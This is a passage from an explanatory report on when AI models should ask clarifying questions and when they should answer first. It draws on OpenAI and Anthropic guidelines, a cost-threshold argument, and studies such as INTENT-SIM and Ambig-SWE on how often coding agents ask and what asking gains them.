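| A developer's request to translate Python into JavaScript, code only | Writes the code, with a comment naming the environment it assumes | Asks which environment |
| What the pill in a blurry photo is for | Asks for the name of the medication | Guesses ibuprofen, or just declines |

The rejected reply about the Giants names the team it assumed, so a fan of the New York Giants would notice the mistake. OpenAI evidently doesn't think naming the assumption is enough when other readings are about as likely.

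Anthropic leans further towards answering. Its standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, included in *System Prompts*, say that users who leave out minor details typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information, for instance when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a search or the user's calendar could fill the gap, Claude should try that before asking. An earlier version of *System Prompts* told Claude to address an ambiguous query before asking about it, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

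Under Anthropic's rule, Claude would probably write the Valentine's card and let the user change it. But the passage doesn't tell Claude to state its assumptions, so it could make them without mentioning them. Both companies' rules should lead the model to ask the dog's owner a question, and OpenAI lists incorrect medication doses among the mistakes it most wants to avoid.

Researchers therefore sometimes count it as a failure when a model doesn't ask a clarifying question, even though it is doing what a developer told it to do. This probably doesn't explain why the Claude models in Su and Cardie's tests rarely asked, because Anthropic uses these prompts in its apps and not in the programming interface that researchers normally use.

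Models also break the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for ambiguous requests, and they tested each of the 225 clauses with fewer than three prompts on average. In Wen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 usually gave no sign that anything was missing, which seems to conflict with a rule about stating assumptions.

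### The case for answering first

The rule for asking in the first section treats the model's first answer as final, but a user who sees a wrong assumption can correct it. Let p be the chance that the model's guess is what the user meant, c the cost to the user of replying to a question, and r the cost of reading an answer to the wrong question. Asking first always costs c. Answering first costs nothing if the guess is right and r + c if it is wrong, because the user reads the answer and then has to explain. So answering first is cheaper when

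(1 − p)(r + c) < c, or p > r/(r + c).

If reading the wrong answer is as much trouble as replying to a question, the threshold is 1/2. Taking "Rochester" to mean the city in New York probably passes it, but taking "the Giants" to mean the San Francisco team probably doesn't, because two other well-known teams share the name. The formula works only if the user notices the assumption and can still undo its effects, so it doesn't apply when the model leaves the assumption unstated or when the dog has already swallowed the dose.

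How much clarification helps depends partly on how often one reading dominates. Zhang and Choi scored the same models once with every listed reading of a trivia question counting equally and once with the readings weighted by how likely people were to mean them. With equal weights, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When readings were weighted by likelihood, the gain was 10 points, because GPT-3 already guessed the common readings fairly well.

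Zhang and Choi took the realistic weights from the original answers in Natural Questions, so the "intended" reading is the one that the annotator's single page supported, which may not be what the person searching had in mind. Asking may therefore be worth somewhat more than the 10 points.

A model needs its own estimate of what users mean to decide which requests to ask about. In Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, the model writes a clarifying question and then answers it ten times as if it were the user. A second model groups the replies by meaning, and the entropy of the groups measures how much the simulated users' intentions vary. For the request "how many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk", 60% meant the back of a car and 40% a storage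 chest, which gives 0.67. If the model can ask about only one of these requests, it should ask about the translation because its entropy is higher.

Zhang and Choi tested this on trivia, English-to-French translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how often a method ranks a request that clarification would fix above one that it wouldn't. Random ranking would score 0.5. INTENT-SIM beat the other methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but its best score was only 0.628, with GPT-3 on trivia, and it scored 0.501 with the smallest Llama 2 model on the same questions.

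They also limited how often each method could ask. When GPT-3 could ask for clarification on 30% of the trivia questions, choosing them with INTENT-SIM captured 49% of the benefit of asking about all of them, compared with 30% for choosing at random. An older method, which measures how much the model's own answers disagree, did equally well. But the full benefit was only about 4.6 percentage points, working back from the reported scores, so asking for clarification 30 times per 100 trivia questions produced roughly two more right answers. Few people would put up with about 13 requests for clarification for each extra right answer about trivia. A newer model would presumably gain more from each clarification, since it would more often know the answer once it understood the request.

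People's patience also depends on how good the questions are, as the complaint about repeated questions in Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### When a wrong guess costs an hour

A list of colleges in the wrong Rochester wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a programmer may spend an hour reviewing and undoing a wrong change to a large program. If replying to a question takes the programmer five minutes, the threshold is 60/65, so a coding agent should be about 92% sure of its guess before going ahead.

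In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much coding agents gain by asking questions. They took 500 bug reports and feature requests for Python projects from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that uses automatic checks to show whether a code change works. GPT-4o reduced each report to a vague summary. The agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus answers from a simulated user. That user, also played by GPT-4o, had the full report and replied "I don't have that information" to any question the report didn't answer.

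One summary left out the name of a method that failed on byte input. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the name and learned that it was `Header.fromstring`.

The table shows how the agents did when they had to ask. Its success rates combine Vijayvargiya and colleagues' figures for tasks where the agent learned which files to change and tasks where it didn't.

| Model | Tasks solved after asking | Share of its success rate with the full report | Questions per task |
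|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | not stated | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

Every model solved significantly more tasks by asking than by working from the summary alone. The largest improvement was 74% in relative terms, about the same as going from 23% of tasks to 40%. (The paper also mentions success rates of 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen, which don't fit the figures behind the table.)

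Gains in real use would probably be smaller. The simulated user always replied, and it knew which files needed changing, which someone reporting a bug often doesn't. GPT-4o's summaries also left out more than real vague reports do. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the real reports more often included error messages and snippets of code.

Asking didn't save the agents any work, either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it didn't, and Qwen averaged about 65 in both cases. But the agents produced more working solutions when they asked.

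Sometimes a guess was good enough. One summary concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years. Based on internet and programming standards it had learned, Qwen assumed that the existing cutoff of 70 was wrong and fixed the problem without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that such lucky assumptions may inflate Qwen's score on the vague summaries. They also suspect that some models had seen the tasks in training.

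### Asking at the right moment

In that experiment, the instructions required the agent to ask questions and said that the user was holding back details. In a second experiment, the agent received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask. The mild instructions said to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong ones said that success depended on having every detail. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent asked at least one question.

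| Model | Mild: summary | Mild: full report | Strong: summary | Strong: full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 clearly distinguished the full reports from the summaries. Llama didn't, and stronger instructions only made it ask about everything. Qwen never asked. It is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at the ordinary version of these tasks, so lack of programming ability can't be the reason. The cause is probably how its developers trained it, but nobody varied the training to check. The summaries were much shorter than the full reports, so an agent could have done well just by asking whenever a report was short.

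The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. Qwen and DeepSeek asked straight away, often about things they could have found in the code. DeepSeek's questions were sometimes too technical for the user to answer. When Qwen learned which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

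When an agent works for hours, its user may not be there to answer questions. OpenAI's solution is for the agent and the user to agree on the limits at the start. In one of its examples, a user wants a business trip to London. The model lists its plan, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for approval once before booking anything. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation would teach users to approve everything without reading.

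The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in ordinary use. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The finding doesn't show how many of the questions were needed, or how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

### Choosing the response for a training example

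If one reading is much more likely than the others and a mistake would be minor, the example response should answer and say which reading it assumed, as with Rochester. If no other reading is plausible, it can answer without naming the reading. The response should ask when several readings are about equally likely, or when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. For a coding task, the example should show the agent reading the code before it asks, and then using the reply.

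A response can also do both. A good reply to the dog's owner would be "At 5 mg/kg, a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg. How much does yours weigh, and could you check the dose on the label?" She learns how the calculation works and can see that 50 mg is only an example.

The right response also depends on context that a dataset may not keep. If a user asks for the Giants' roster and the model remembers that they follow the San Francisco Giants, listing that team's players is correct. But if the developers save the question and the roster without the memory, the model appears to have guessed with no evidence. The dog doses have the same problem when the examples leave out the weights their writers knew.

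Several of the training methods in earlier sections make no allowance for answers that state an assumption. CIGAsk subtracts 0.3 whenever the model answers an ambiguous request without asking, so it would penalise the reply about Rochester that OpenAI wants. Kim and colleagues' method replaces the answer with a request for clarification. Double-turn labels give the direct answer no credit if the user meant Minnesota, even though that user could correct it in one message. A reward based on several future turns, like CollabLLM's, fits the developers' rules better, because the simulated user can correct the assumption and the reward counts the extra reading and typing.
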